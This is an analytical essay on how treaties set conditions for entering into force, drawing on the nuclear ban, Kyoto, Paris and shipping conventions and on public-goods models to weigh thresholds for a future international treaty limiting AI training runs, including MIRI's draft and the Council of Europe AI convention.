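States joined the nuclear ban more slowly after it entered into force, even though a treaty in force looks more serious than one that may never take effect. An average of sixteen a year joined from 2018 to 2020, while the campaign was still trying to reach the fifty ratifications it needed. Eight joined in 2021 and nine in 2022. Only seven have joined since the start of 2023, including one in 2025 and one so far in 2026. The slowdown does not show that entry into force discouraged anyone. The keenest governments probably ratified first, the pandemic held up parliaments, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the politics of nuclear weapons in Europe. Reaching the threshold may also have removed a useful deadline.

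Early in 2026 the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor said further growth was likely and named Colombia, Djibouti, Mozambique and Zimbabwe as reportedly close to ratifying. By November none of them had ratified. When the Review Conference met, Djibouti and Mozambique were still signalling that they would join soon, according to Perera.

The treaty has had no visible effect on arsenals. The number of warheads available for military use was lowest in 2017, the year the treaty was adopted, and has risen every year since, from 9,272 to about 9,745 at the beginning of 2026. The total, which includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, fell by 144 in 2025, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some old weapons. In March 2026 France announced the first increase in its arsenal in decades. Rivalry among the major powers is enough to explain the build-up, and nobody can know how many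 warheads there would be without the treaty.

There is little evidence about the treaty's effect on finance. The treaty does not mention investment, but its ban on assisting prohibited activities could cover investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Campaigners point to ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, which announced in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in such companies. The announcement came six months after the treaty was adopted and three years before it entered into force. The Netherlands has never signed the treaty and had no legal duty to follow it, so if the treaty influenced ABP, it must have done so through its text and the publicity around it. Norway's state pension fund had begun excluding makers of nuclear weapons in 2006, long before the treaty existed.

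Governments' stated positions have shifted a little. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor classes a state outside the treaty as undecided if it abstains, or has never voted, when the UN General Assembly considers the treaty. The number of undecided states fell from 17 in 2023 to 13 at the end of 2025, as some moved towards support, while the number of opponents stayed at 44. The treaty is gaining support among states with no strong objection to it, but not among those that would have to change their defence policy.

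### Does it create law for those outside?

The nuclear-armed states maintain that the treaty does not concern them. In October 2018 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly declared that it would not bind them and rejected any claim that it contributed to customary international law.

They are right that the treaty does not bind them, since they have not consented to it. Their case on customary law is also strong, because state practice is so divided. Forty-two states, the nine with nuclear weapons and 33 allies, rely partly on those weapons for their defence, and all nine nuclear-armed states vote against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty. Many international lawyers accept that even if a customary rule formed, a state could escape it by objecting consistently from the start. The 2018 declaration looks designed to secure that exemption.

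Supporters mostly reply that each new member adds to the political pressure for disarmament, because it gives up any future claim to nuclear weapons and to an ally's nuclear protection. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor also makes a case for patience. Its figures show that since the pandemic the nuclear ban has gained parties at roughly the same pace as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did at the same age, though from a lower level. Both of those treaties took years to acquire their authority.

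The comparison is fair on numbers but leaves out who the parties were. Neither of the older treaties could enter into force without the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, so both bound major powers from the start, while the nuclear ban still binds none. If political pressure were building, it should appear first in allied democracies, where voters can push a government to change course. Instead, the allies have stopped attending the treaty's meetings as observers, and discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons grew in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea in 2025 and early 2026. The supporters may still be right over several decades, but the record so far gives the nuclear powers little reason to reconsider.

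### How fast other headcount treaties took effect

The nuclear ban was fairly slow to enter into force for a treaty of its kind. The last column gives the time from adoption to entry into force, rounded to the nearest month.

| Treaty | Threshold | Adopted | Entered into force | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | 40 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 17 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 50 | April 2013 | December 2014 | 21 |
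| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 30 | May 2008 | August 2010 | 26 |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | 60 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 31 |
| WTO fisheries subsidies agreement | Two-thirds of members (111) | June 2022 | September 2025 | 39 |
| Nuclear ban | 50 | July 2017 | January 2021 | 42 |
| Rome Statute (International Criminal Court) | 60 | July 1998 | July 2002 | 47 |

All seven took effect within four years, while the test ban is still not in force after thirty. The size of the threshold does not reliably predict speed. The fisheries agreement reached 111 acceptances in less time than the nuclear ban took to reach fifty. Dividing the threshold by the months taken gives a rough rate of 2.8 states a month for fisheries, 2.4 for mines, 1.3 for the criminal court and 1.2 for the nuclear ban. The rate for the cluster munitions treaty was slightly lower than that, but it took effect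 in just over two years because it needed only thirty states.

Major powers do sometimes join treaties whose entry into force depends only on the number of ratifications. The United States, China and the European Union had all accepted the fisheries agreement before it took effect. They already belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO), had negotiated the text there, and were giving up certain subsidies rather than weapons. By contrast, the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out of the mine and cluster munitions treaties and the Rome Statute. The Arms Trade Treaty also took effect without the United States and China, though China acceded in 2020.

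These examples make headcounts look more reliable than they are, because every treaty in the table entered into force. The Vienna Convention needed only 35 ratifications and took more than ten years to get them. The 1990 convention on migrant workers' rights needed 20 and took more than 12 years, since few of the countries where migrants work wanted to join. The Rotterdam Rules on shipping contracts, from 2008, also need 20 and are still not in force. Drafters also choose the number with some idea of how many states are ready to ratify, so quick entry into force may reflect their forecast more than the clause itself.

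A quick start also doesn't guarantee that members will stay. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Convention. All five border Russia, which never joined. Once they feared a Russian attack, they no longer thought it worth the risk to keep a limit that Russia had not accepted. Britain, China and Russia had this danger in mind in 1996 when they insisted on a list of states that must ratify the test ban before it could take effect.

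### Fifty states with nothing to stop

An AI treaty would share another weakness of the nuclear ban, which is that states that do none of the regulated activity can meet a headcount threshold by themselves. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 152 of the world's 197 states already acted in line with all of the ban's prohibitions in 2025, whether or not they had joined. Another 43 did not, and none of them was a party. Even a threshold of 150 could have been met without any nuclear-armed state or its allies.

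Suppose an AI treaty capped the size of training runs and entered into force once any fifty states ratified it. States with no company able to exceed the cap would give up almost nothing by ratifying, so they would probably ratify first. The treaty could then enter into force without limiting any existing developer. Its parties would meet, file reports and perhaps issue declarations about the dangers of advanced AI, while training continued in the United States and China.

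Their promises would still have some value. The nuclear ban forbids its parties to host other countries' weapons, and an AI treaty could forbid them to host prohibited training runs. A government that has no large data centres today would be bound before a foreign developer offered to build one. That could stop new sites from opening in places with cheap power and permissive laws. It would do much less to restrain developers in the United States and China, which already have most of the computing capacity they need at home.

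## Thresholds weighted by share, and how high to set them

A weighted threshold would stop fifty uninvolved states from bringing an AI treaty into force by themselves. But if the drafters set the required share a little too high, they give a veto to the state with the most regulated activity, and that state may be the least willing to join.

### How Russia became pivotal to the Kyoto Protocol

To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifying parties, including industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions (Article 25, in UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). China and India could count towards the 55 parties but not the 55 per cent, and the protocol set them no targets for cutting emissions.

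No country had a veto at first. The United States had produced 36 per cent of the group's emissions, according to the Sun Journal, so the other industrialised countries had 64 per cent, nine points more than the protocol needed. When President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, those nine points became the only margin, and any country with a larger share could block the protocol. Russia had 17 per cent:

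100 − 36 − 17 = 47

Without the United States and Russia, the protocol would be eight points short of the threshold even if every other industrialised country ratified. UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005) describes Russian ratification as "vital" once the Americans had left. Australia, with about 2 per cent, also refused to ratify, which cut the margin above the threshold to about seven points. Japan had 8.5 per cent, so it narrowly became pivotal too.

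Russia and Japan both used their position in 2001, when governments were still deciding how much of the carbon absorbed by managed forests a country could count against its emissions. A deal in Bonn that July allowed Russia 17.6 million tonnes of carbon a year, and a second in Marrakesh in November raised this to 33 million. Japan obtained 13 million.

Russia had an easy emissions target. Encyclopedia.com's *Kyoto Protocol* gives it as 0 per cent, meaning no increase over 1990, and the collapse of Soviet-era industry had since cut Russian emissions by roughly a third. Russia could sell its unused allowance to other countries, although the United States, the biggest likely buyer, had just rejected the protocol. Even so, Russia did not ratify until November 2004. In May of that year the European Union had concluded its negotiations with Russia over joining the World Trade Organization, and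 Vladimir Putin said straight away that this would help Russia's attitude to Kyoto.

Iceland's ratification of the Kyoto Protocol on 23 May 2002 was the 55th. A clause that counted only parties would have brought the protocol into force that August, two and a half years before it took effect in February 2005. The European Union and Japan ratified within a fortnight of Iceland, so they would have been members almost from the start. The longer wait brought in Russia, on terms that required no cut in Russian emissions. By then the protocol had 128 parties, and 30 industrialised countries had binding targets, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005*. The industrialised countries that ratified before Russia had about 44 per cent of the 1990 emissions. A requirement of 40 per cent would still have guaranteed that major emitters were bound, and it would have left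 Russia without a veto to bargain with.

### The same formula in eleven months, and shipping treaties that took over a decade

Article 21 of the 2015 Paris Agreement uses almost the same formula as Kyoto. It requires 55 parties that account for at least an estimated 55 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, but it counts global emissions rather than only those of industrialised countries. The table compares it with other weighted treaties.

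| Treaty | Condition | Adopted | Entered into force | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the controlled substances | September 1987 | January 1989 | 16 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | December 1997 | February 2005 | 86 |
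| Ballast water convention | 30 states with 35% of merchant shipping tonnage | February 2004 | September 2017 | 163 |
| Hong Kong convention (ship recycling) | 15 states with 40% of tonnage and enough recycling capacity | May 2009 | June 2025 | 193 |

The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly because the biggest emitters wanted to join. The United States and China, with about 38 per cent of emissions between them, joined together in September 2016, and the European Union took the total past 55 per cent a month later. President Obama joined without a Senate vote, which he could defend because the agreement lets each country set its own target and does not make that target legally binding. If both superpowers had stayed out, the rest of the world would have had 62 per cent of emissions. Russia's share was about 7.5 per cent, so the others would again have needed it to reach 55 per cent,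 and it did not join until October 2019.

Shipping treaties usually weigh states by the tonnage of the merchant ships registered under their flags. The ballast water convention requires ships to treat the water they carry for balance, so that they don't spread species between oceans. To take effect, it needed 30 states with 35 per cent of the world's tonnage. That share could change even when no state ratified, because fleets grow and ships change flags. By late 2012, 36 states had ratified, but they had only 29 per cent of the tonnage. Almost four years later, in September 2016, Finland's very small fleet took the total just past 35 per cent, and the convention took effect a year after that. Panama, whose registry had more than a sixth of the world's tonnage, could have ended the wait at any time, but it joined a month after Finland.

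The Hong Kong convention added a third condition, that the ratifying states' yards be able to recycle at least 3 per cent of those states' combined fleets each year. Most shipbreaking takes place in a handful of countries, chiefly in South Asia, while the largest fleets fly the flags of countries with hardly any yards. Each large fleet that joined therefore raised the recycling capacity required. The conditions were met only when Liberia, with its large fleet, and Bangladesh, with its shipbreaking yards, joined on the same day in June 2023. An AI treaty that required both a share of computing power and a share of chip production could stall in the same way.

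### What share of AI compute could start a treaty?

For a treaty on training large models, the obvious weight is AI compute, the specialised computing capacity used to train and run them. Call the required share T. States other than the superpowers can reach it only if

T ≤ 1 − (American share) − (Chinese share)

and they can reach that maximum only if every one of them joins.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had about 15 per cent, which left about 10 per cent for everyone else. A later estimate by the research group Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and Chinese production data. It finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves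 about 18 per cent for everyone else.

The older estimate covers large computing clusters and the newer one covers chips, so the higher figure doesn't show that other countries are catching up. The latest deliveries suggest they are falling behind. The United States took 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's figures. If China's share stayed near a tenth, all other countries together received about 12 per cent.

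With shares of 72, 10 and 18 per cent, the level of T determines which of the two countries must join:

| Required share of AI compute | Who must ratify |
|---|---|
| Up to 18% | Neither superpower, if enough other states join |
| Above 18%, up to 28% | At least one of them |
| Above 28%, up to 90% | The United States |
| Above 90% | Both |

A 55 per cent requirement copied from Kyoto or Paris would therefore amount to naming the United States as a required party, because China and all the other countries together could reach only 28 per cent without it. China's ratification would not affect whether the threshold was met, since American ratification alone would meet it. China could fairly object that such a clause lets the United States alone decide when the treaty enters into force.

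Even 18 per cent is too high in practice, because reaching it would require every country with AI chips outside the superpowers to ratify. If the willing countries have half of that compute, the highest threshold they can meet is 9 per cent of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the share outside the superpowers will be no higher in 2031, with around 5 per cent of world compute in Europe and around 11 per cent in countries other than the United States, China and Europe.

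An AI treaty could get round this by following Kyoto, whose drafters measured the 55 per cent within a chosen group of countries. It could require ratification by states that together have at least half of the AI compute outside the United States and China. Neither superpower could then block the treaty. Countries with no data centres still couldn't bring it into force alone, and it would have to cover many of the places to which American or Chinese developers might move. A third country could still block it if that country had more than half of the remaining compute, so the drafters would need to check each country's share before choosing the threshold.

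### Measuring the shares

The drafters would also have to decide which country a data centre's compute belongs to. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it in other countries. If the treaty counted by owner, an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates would add to the American share, and Emirati ratification would not count it towards the threshold. Counting by location makes more sense, because the Emirates can inspect or shut down a building on their own territory.

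China's share depends heavily on how it is measured. It has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their performance, because many of its chips are weaker models. Smuggling makes the share harder to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds in the notes to its own charts of AI computing.

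For these reasons, an official table in an annex would be safer than a reference to "world compute", which could lead to a dispute over whether the treaty was in force. Kyoto's negotiators issued such a table of 1990 emissions with the protocol. AI figures go out of date much faster. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, it will be about six times as large after two years, and a table from 2026 will cover only about a sixth of the stock in 2028. The depositary could update the table every year, but then the willing states might reach the threshold one year and fall below it the next without anyone leaving. A sensible compromise would be to update the table every year but count each ratification at the share the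 state had on the day of deposit.

### Other things to weigh

A threshold based on the compute used to train frontier models would reflect the danger more closely than one based on total compute, but it would be even harder to meet. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China have nearly all of this compute, so almost any threshold above zero would require at least one of them to join.

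If a threshold were weighted by share of the chip supply chain, the pivotal state would vary with the stage measured. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A threshold based on chip fabrication would therefore depend on Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state and which cannot join treaties open only to UN members. A threshold based on the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, would depend on the Netherlands, home of their only maker, ASML. One based on raw materials would depend on China, which has about 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

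Broad trade statistics spread the weight more evenly among countries. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* gives figures from the insurer Allianz Trade for 2025 exports of AI-related goods. Asia accounted for 65 per cent, including 18 per cent from China, 12 per cent from Taiwan and 11 per cent from Hong Kong. The other Asian exporters therefore had 24 per cent, enough to meet a 20 per cent requirement without either superpower. But these goods include ordinary chips and all kinds of digital equipment, so a large exporter may be unable to train or stop a frontier model.

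Market size is easier to measure. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world economic output and China roughly a sixth, which leaves more than half to other countries. One proposal for an AI treaty would require only 20 per cent of world GDP and population. A large combined market also gives the parties some influence over foreign developers that want customers there. Meeting a market-size threshold does not show that any training run takes place under the treaty's rules. Market size may still be the right measure for a treaty that has to start without the superpowers, because such a treaty can influence the leading developers long before it can bind them.

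### A model of minimum participation

Suppose the drafters have settled on what to count. To see how high the number should be, it helps to start with identical states. Economists treat a treaty of this kind as a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they help to pay for it. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, set out a simple version. Take 20 states. Joining costs a state 4.5, and each member's compliance gives all 20 states, members and outsiders, a benefit of 1. With k members, the gains compared with having no treaty are

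member: k − 4.5
outsider: k

Without a threshold no state joins, because joining has a cost of 4.5 and a state gets back only 1 from its own effort. Each member would lose 0.5 in a group of four and gain 0.5 in a group of five, so five is the smallest group worth joining. In general, the smallest such group is the cost of joining divided by the benefit each member gets from one member's effort, rounded up.

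A threshold changes the decision. If the treaty needs 18 members and 17 have joined, the next state is choosing between 13.5 as a member and nothing at all, so it joins. Once there are 18, another state would pay 4.5 to add 1 to its own benefit, and it stays out. Membership therefore settles exactly at the threshold:

| Threshold | Gain of each member | Gain of each outsider | Total for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
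| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 77.5 |
| 18 | 13.5 | 18 | 279 |
| 20 | 15.5 | no outsiders | 310 |

In the model, the highest threshold is best if all 20 states are willing to join. If two of them refuse whatever happens, a threshold of 20 gives everyone nothing and a threshold of 18 gives each member 13.5. Suppose the other 18 are certain to join, and the two doubtful states will stay out of any treaty that can start without them. A member then does better under a threshold of 20 than under 18 only if the chance that both doubtful states ratify is more than 13.5 ÷ 15.5, or 87 per cent, and the chance that the United States and China would both ratify is far below that.

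An outsider would also like the others to agree on a demanding threshold, provided they can meet it without the outsider. Under a threshold of 18, the outsider gains 18, more than any member. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) used this kind of reasoning to explain why countries that do not intend to sign a treaty often agree to its minimum participation rule. The later version, *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (2009), models treaty-making as a three-stage game and finds that countries settle on a binding threshold below full membership. In the AI case, though, the United States and China may not want the treaty to succeed at all, which would give them a strong reason to propose a threshold that nobody can meet.

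Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, studied ratification levels for a climate treaty. They found that the best level varied little with circumstances, and that a larger number of countries could improve a treaty's prospects.

### Would the members really stop?

If one state left a treaty with 20 members, the other 19 would probably carry on, because each would gain 14.5 by doing so and nothing by stopping. The reasoning above assumes instead that the treaty would collapse. The state that left would gain 19 instead of 15.5, and every member can work this out in advance, so each is tempted to leave. The same is true at every size down to six members. The threat to stop if one state leaves is believable only at five members, because the remaining four would each lose 0.5 by carrying on and so would stop.

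In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett made this problem central to the theory of environmental treaties. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, explains that the standard model therefore predicts small coalitions and fails to account for widely joined treaties such as the Montreal Protocol. He lists a minimum participation clause among the changes economists have made to the model to explain such treaties. The clause helps only if each government believes that the others would not respond to its refusal by agreeing on a lower threshold.

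Treaty law further weakens the threat. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty says otherwise. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, continued after Canada left in 2012. Drafters can write a different rule, as in the Genocide Convention, which ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than 16 parties. An AI treaty could contain a similar clause for its most burdensome duties, so that a state considering withdrawal would know that its rivals might be released too. But the clause would also let a few departures end those duties, and several states can leave within months of one another, as happened recently with the Mine Ban Convention.

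### Eighteen states that supply too little

Identical states are a poor picture of AI. Keep the cost of joining at 4.5, but suppose that each of the 18 smaller states supplies a benefit of only 0.2, because most of the dangerous training happens elsewhere. If all 18 join, each receives

18 × 0.2 = 3.6

and pays 4.5, so it is 0.9 worse off than with no treaty. No threshold can rescue this treaty. A threshold assures each state that the others will contribute, but here the full set of contributions is worth less than it costs.

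The cost of a training cap would also be close to zero for a country with no AI industry, so it might join willingly. The numbers better fit a country such as France or Japan, whose companies would have to accept a limit that their American competitors ignore. The cost to these countries may even rise while the United States stays out, since a capped company could move there.

One remedy is to choose less burdensome duties. Eighteen states gain from a duty if its burden on each is less than 18 times the benefit that each supplies to every member. The cap in this example fails because its burden is 22.5 times that benefit. A duty to share reports of dangerous incidents might impose a burden of 0.2 and supply a benefit of 0.05, a ratio of only four. Five members would then be enough for each to gain, and with 18 members each would gain 0.7.

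Another remedy is a staged obligation, under which the cap takes effect only once a superpower joins. Suppose each superpower would supply a benefit of 8.2, so that all 20 states together still supply 20. If one superpower joined the 18 smaller states, the total benefit would rise from 3.6 to 11.8, and each smaller state would go from a net loss of 0.9 under the cap to a net gain of 7.3. The smaller states could ratify the whole treaty at the start and apply the cap only once they would gain from it.

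### What people do in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues tested their model on 72 people, in groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round the players first voted on how many members an agreement needed, and the most popular number won. They then decided one by one whether to join, and could see how many others had joined or refused. Joining cost 10 points and, in the basic version, gave every player in the group 4.5, so members gained only if at least three players joined.

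In half the groups every contribution counted, so the best agreement included all six players and gave each of them 17 points more than no agreement. These players chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and when they did, the agreement formed 95 per cent of the time. Groups earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum possible. Earlier experiments with similar incentives but no vote on a threshold reached between 22 and about 60 per cent.

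In the other groups only the first three contributions counted, so the best agreement had three members and three outsiders. Each member gained 3.5 points and each outsider 13.5. The players chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the agreement then formed in only 28. In most of the 31 failures, a player who could have completed the group turned down a gain of 3.5 points. Players who had voted for a threshold of three caused 18 of the failures. In another 31 rounds the players chose a threshold of six, even though the last three contributions added nothing. McEvoy and colleagues explain both results by a dislike of inequality. Many players would accept no gain, or waste other people's points, to avoid contributing while someone else gained more.

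The experiment involved only twelve groups playing for small sums, so the percentages should not be applied to governments. But governments have refused treaties on similar grounds. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against the United States signing a climate treaty that set limits for industrialised countries but not for developing ones. European or Japanese legislators could make the same objection to a cap on training runs that did not apply to American and Chinese companies, even if the cap would benefit their own countries.

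Other experiments suggest that a well-chosen threshold will not be enough by itself. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, found that players often failed to coordinate even when a threshold gave them good reason to contribute. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that asking less of members did not attract more of them. Players did better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. In *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), the same economists report that more players joined when they set the commitments themselves in this way. Lightening the duties in an AI treaty may therefore not attract more members, and the governments expected to ratify first may need to help choose those duties.

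Governments are also likely to disagree about how high to set the threshold. *Minimum participation rules in international environmental agreements* (Kesternich 2015) surveyed delegates to the climate negotiations. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer large minimum memberships, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small club of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition wanted emission thresholds low enough for a treaty to start without them. In an AI negotiation, a government that wants to be free to stay out may well argue for a low threshold too, so its support for one does not show that it intends to ratify.

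## What existing AI treaties and drafts say about entry into force

Governments and researchers have already written several AI treaties, in whole or in part, and their conditions for entry into force vary widely. One draft would take effect once any two states ratify it. Another gives the United States and China control of nearly everything but has no clause on when it takes effect. A third text, which the United States has signed, needs only five ratifications but has received just one in two years.

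### A convention that needs five ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they accept no cap on training. The convention has a low threshold for entry into force. Under Article 30, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council members. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts once those ratifications are in place.

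Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). By late October only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the three-month wait would run into March, and the convention would take effect in April 2027 at the earliest. The convention was adopted in May 2024 and had one ratification after 29 months, whereas the Convention on Cluster Munitions needed thirty and entered into force 26 months after its adoption.

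Part of the explanation is how the clause counts ratifications. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none of them has signed. The EU has joined for its whole territory, and its ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council members, because the EU itself is not a member. Unless EU countries also ratify separately, those three must come from the Council's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Andorra and San Marino.

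The clause also gives states no reason to ratify quickly. A threshold speeds up ratification when each state badly wants what entry into force would bring, as the players did in the experiments by McEvoy and colleagues. Here, the fifth ratification would bring a set of principles that a government can already follow at home, and a meeting of the parties to discuss them. Governments also have work to do before they ratify. Article 3 makes each one choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or to deal with those companies by other measures. Norway and the EU chose the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU could point to its AI Act, which was already law. A country with no such act may have to write one or explain why it needs none, which would probably be slow.

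The final clauses of the Council of Europe's AI treaty allow only the Council's members, the EU and countries that took part in the negotiations to sign. This is narrower than the "global instrument, open to the world" promised in a March 2024 Council of Europe statement, which Backer (2024) reproduces. The United States took part in the negotiations and signed on the first day, so it can ratify at any time without other countries' approval.

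China did not take part, so under Article 31 the Committee of Ministers, which governs the Council, can invite it to accede only once the convention is in force and only if every party consents. Any party could therefore block China, including the United States if it ratified first. China would have no say in whether the United States ratified.

Council of Europe conventions usually work this way, to stop governments from joining a human rights treaty only for the prestige. This would be a bad clause to copy in a treaty on dangerous AI, where the main aim is to get the leading developers' governments to join.

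### MIRI's draft: a council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all intellectual tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a full treaty drafted by MIRI researchers for this purpose, with a commentary on each article. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Those limits are severe, since about thirty models had already used more than 10^25 operations by 2025.

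An Executive Council, which "initially consists of" the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus, so either country can block any decision. The Council appoints the head of the technical body that does the daily work, and each member can veto that body's decisions. The Council must also approve every short-notice inspection. Its members pay the regular budget and can amend the treaty by themselves. The other parties receive each proposed amendment with an explanation and may send recommendations, but they have no vote, and a party that dislikes an amendment can only withdraw.

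Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the treaty can adapt to new technology faster when fewer countries must agree to a change. They also think that a pause by either country alone would not be enough. By their estimate, an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

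MIRI's *Summary* goes through all fifteen of the draft's articles and mentions none on ratification, accession or entry into force, although the draft itself refers to the date on which it "entered into force". The Vienna Convention's default rule would therefore apply, and the treaty would enter into force only after every government that negotiated it had ratified it. If only the United States and China negotiated it, the effect would be the same as a clause naming both as required ratifiers. MIRI expects other countries to join after the first two, but the draft has no accession clause to let them do so.

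A lawyer could fill this gap quickly, and Scher and colleagues offer the text only as an example for negotiators to revise. It is harder to work out what would be left of the text if both the United States and China refused to join.

If Japan, France, Brazil and thirty other countries ratified the draft as it stands, nobody would sit on the Executive Council, so nobody could appoint the technical body's head, adopt a budget, order an inspection or amend the text. The Council couldn't expand either, because it would have no members to admit new ones. Each party would still have to ban the largest training runs on its own territory, gather its AI chips into monitored facilities, and protect whistleblowers, including by offering them asylum. Those duties would have some value without a council, though no one would check whether the parties carried them out.

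The approval rule would work badly if the United States and China stayed out of the treaty. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. If neither country sent inspectors, a Japanese university could not lawfully train even a fairly small model, while American companies could train models of any size. The treaty would then restrict its members more than it would if both countries had joined.

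Drafters could avoid most of this by setting a rule for who sits on the council instead of naming the countries. For example, seats could go to the five parties with the most AI compute. Willing states would run the treaty at first, and the United States and China would take their seats on the day they joined. But the two countries would not get the exclusive control that the draft offers, which may be its main attraction to them.

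In a separate essay, MIRI argues that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", because a coalition that controls chips, chip factories and cloud computing can detect and obstruct dangerous projects elsewhere. But that coalition includes the United States and China from early on, and the countries outside it are mostly weaker. MIRI's suggested path to adoption also starts with those two, who would jointly promise not to use AI for things like attacks on critical infrastructure. MIRI also points out a problem that applies to any coalition that starts small, which is that the burden of monitoring non-parties is heaviest for each member at the start, when there are many countries to watch and few to share the work.

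Scher and colleagues also have a useful idea for Taiwan, which could not join a treaty open only to UN members. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the AI treaty's principles, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is not a party to that treaty, but international inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. If the United States stayed outside the AI treaty, another government would have to take its role in a similar arrangement, and China would surely object.

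### Twenty per cent of the world's economy and people

Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, assume instead that neither superpower will cooperate at first. They propose an agreement among middle powers, countries with economic weight but no leading AI developer. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Members would then restrict AI-related trade with countries outside the agreement and impose growing penalties on anyone doing dangerous AI research beyond agreed limits. They would also claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. The rules for checking compliance would resemble those in MIRI's draft.

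The reasoning behind the 20 per cent threshold is that a much smaller group could not put real pressure on a superpower, while a much larger one might be impossible to assemble without a superpower's help. Waiting for 20 per cent also lets governments show one another that they are willing before any of them has to confront Washington or Beijing. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that each new member will then increase the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining first, so both might join.

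The example below uses a coalition of rich countries and the EU to show how hard the test is to meet. Shares are rounded figures for 2025, with GDP measured at market exchange rates.

| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5.4% |
| Japan | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
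| Australia | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **30%** | **9%** |

This group would easily meet the GDP condition. The EU's economy alone is bigger than China's at current prices, as Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* points out, and the EU and Japan together would pass 20 per cent. If the drafters adjusted GDP for purchasing power, the group's share would fall to roughly 23 per cent, which is still enough.

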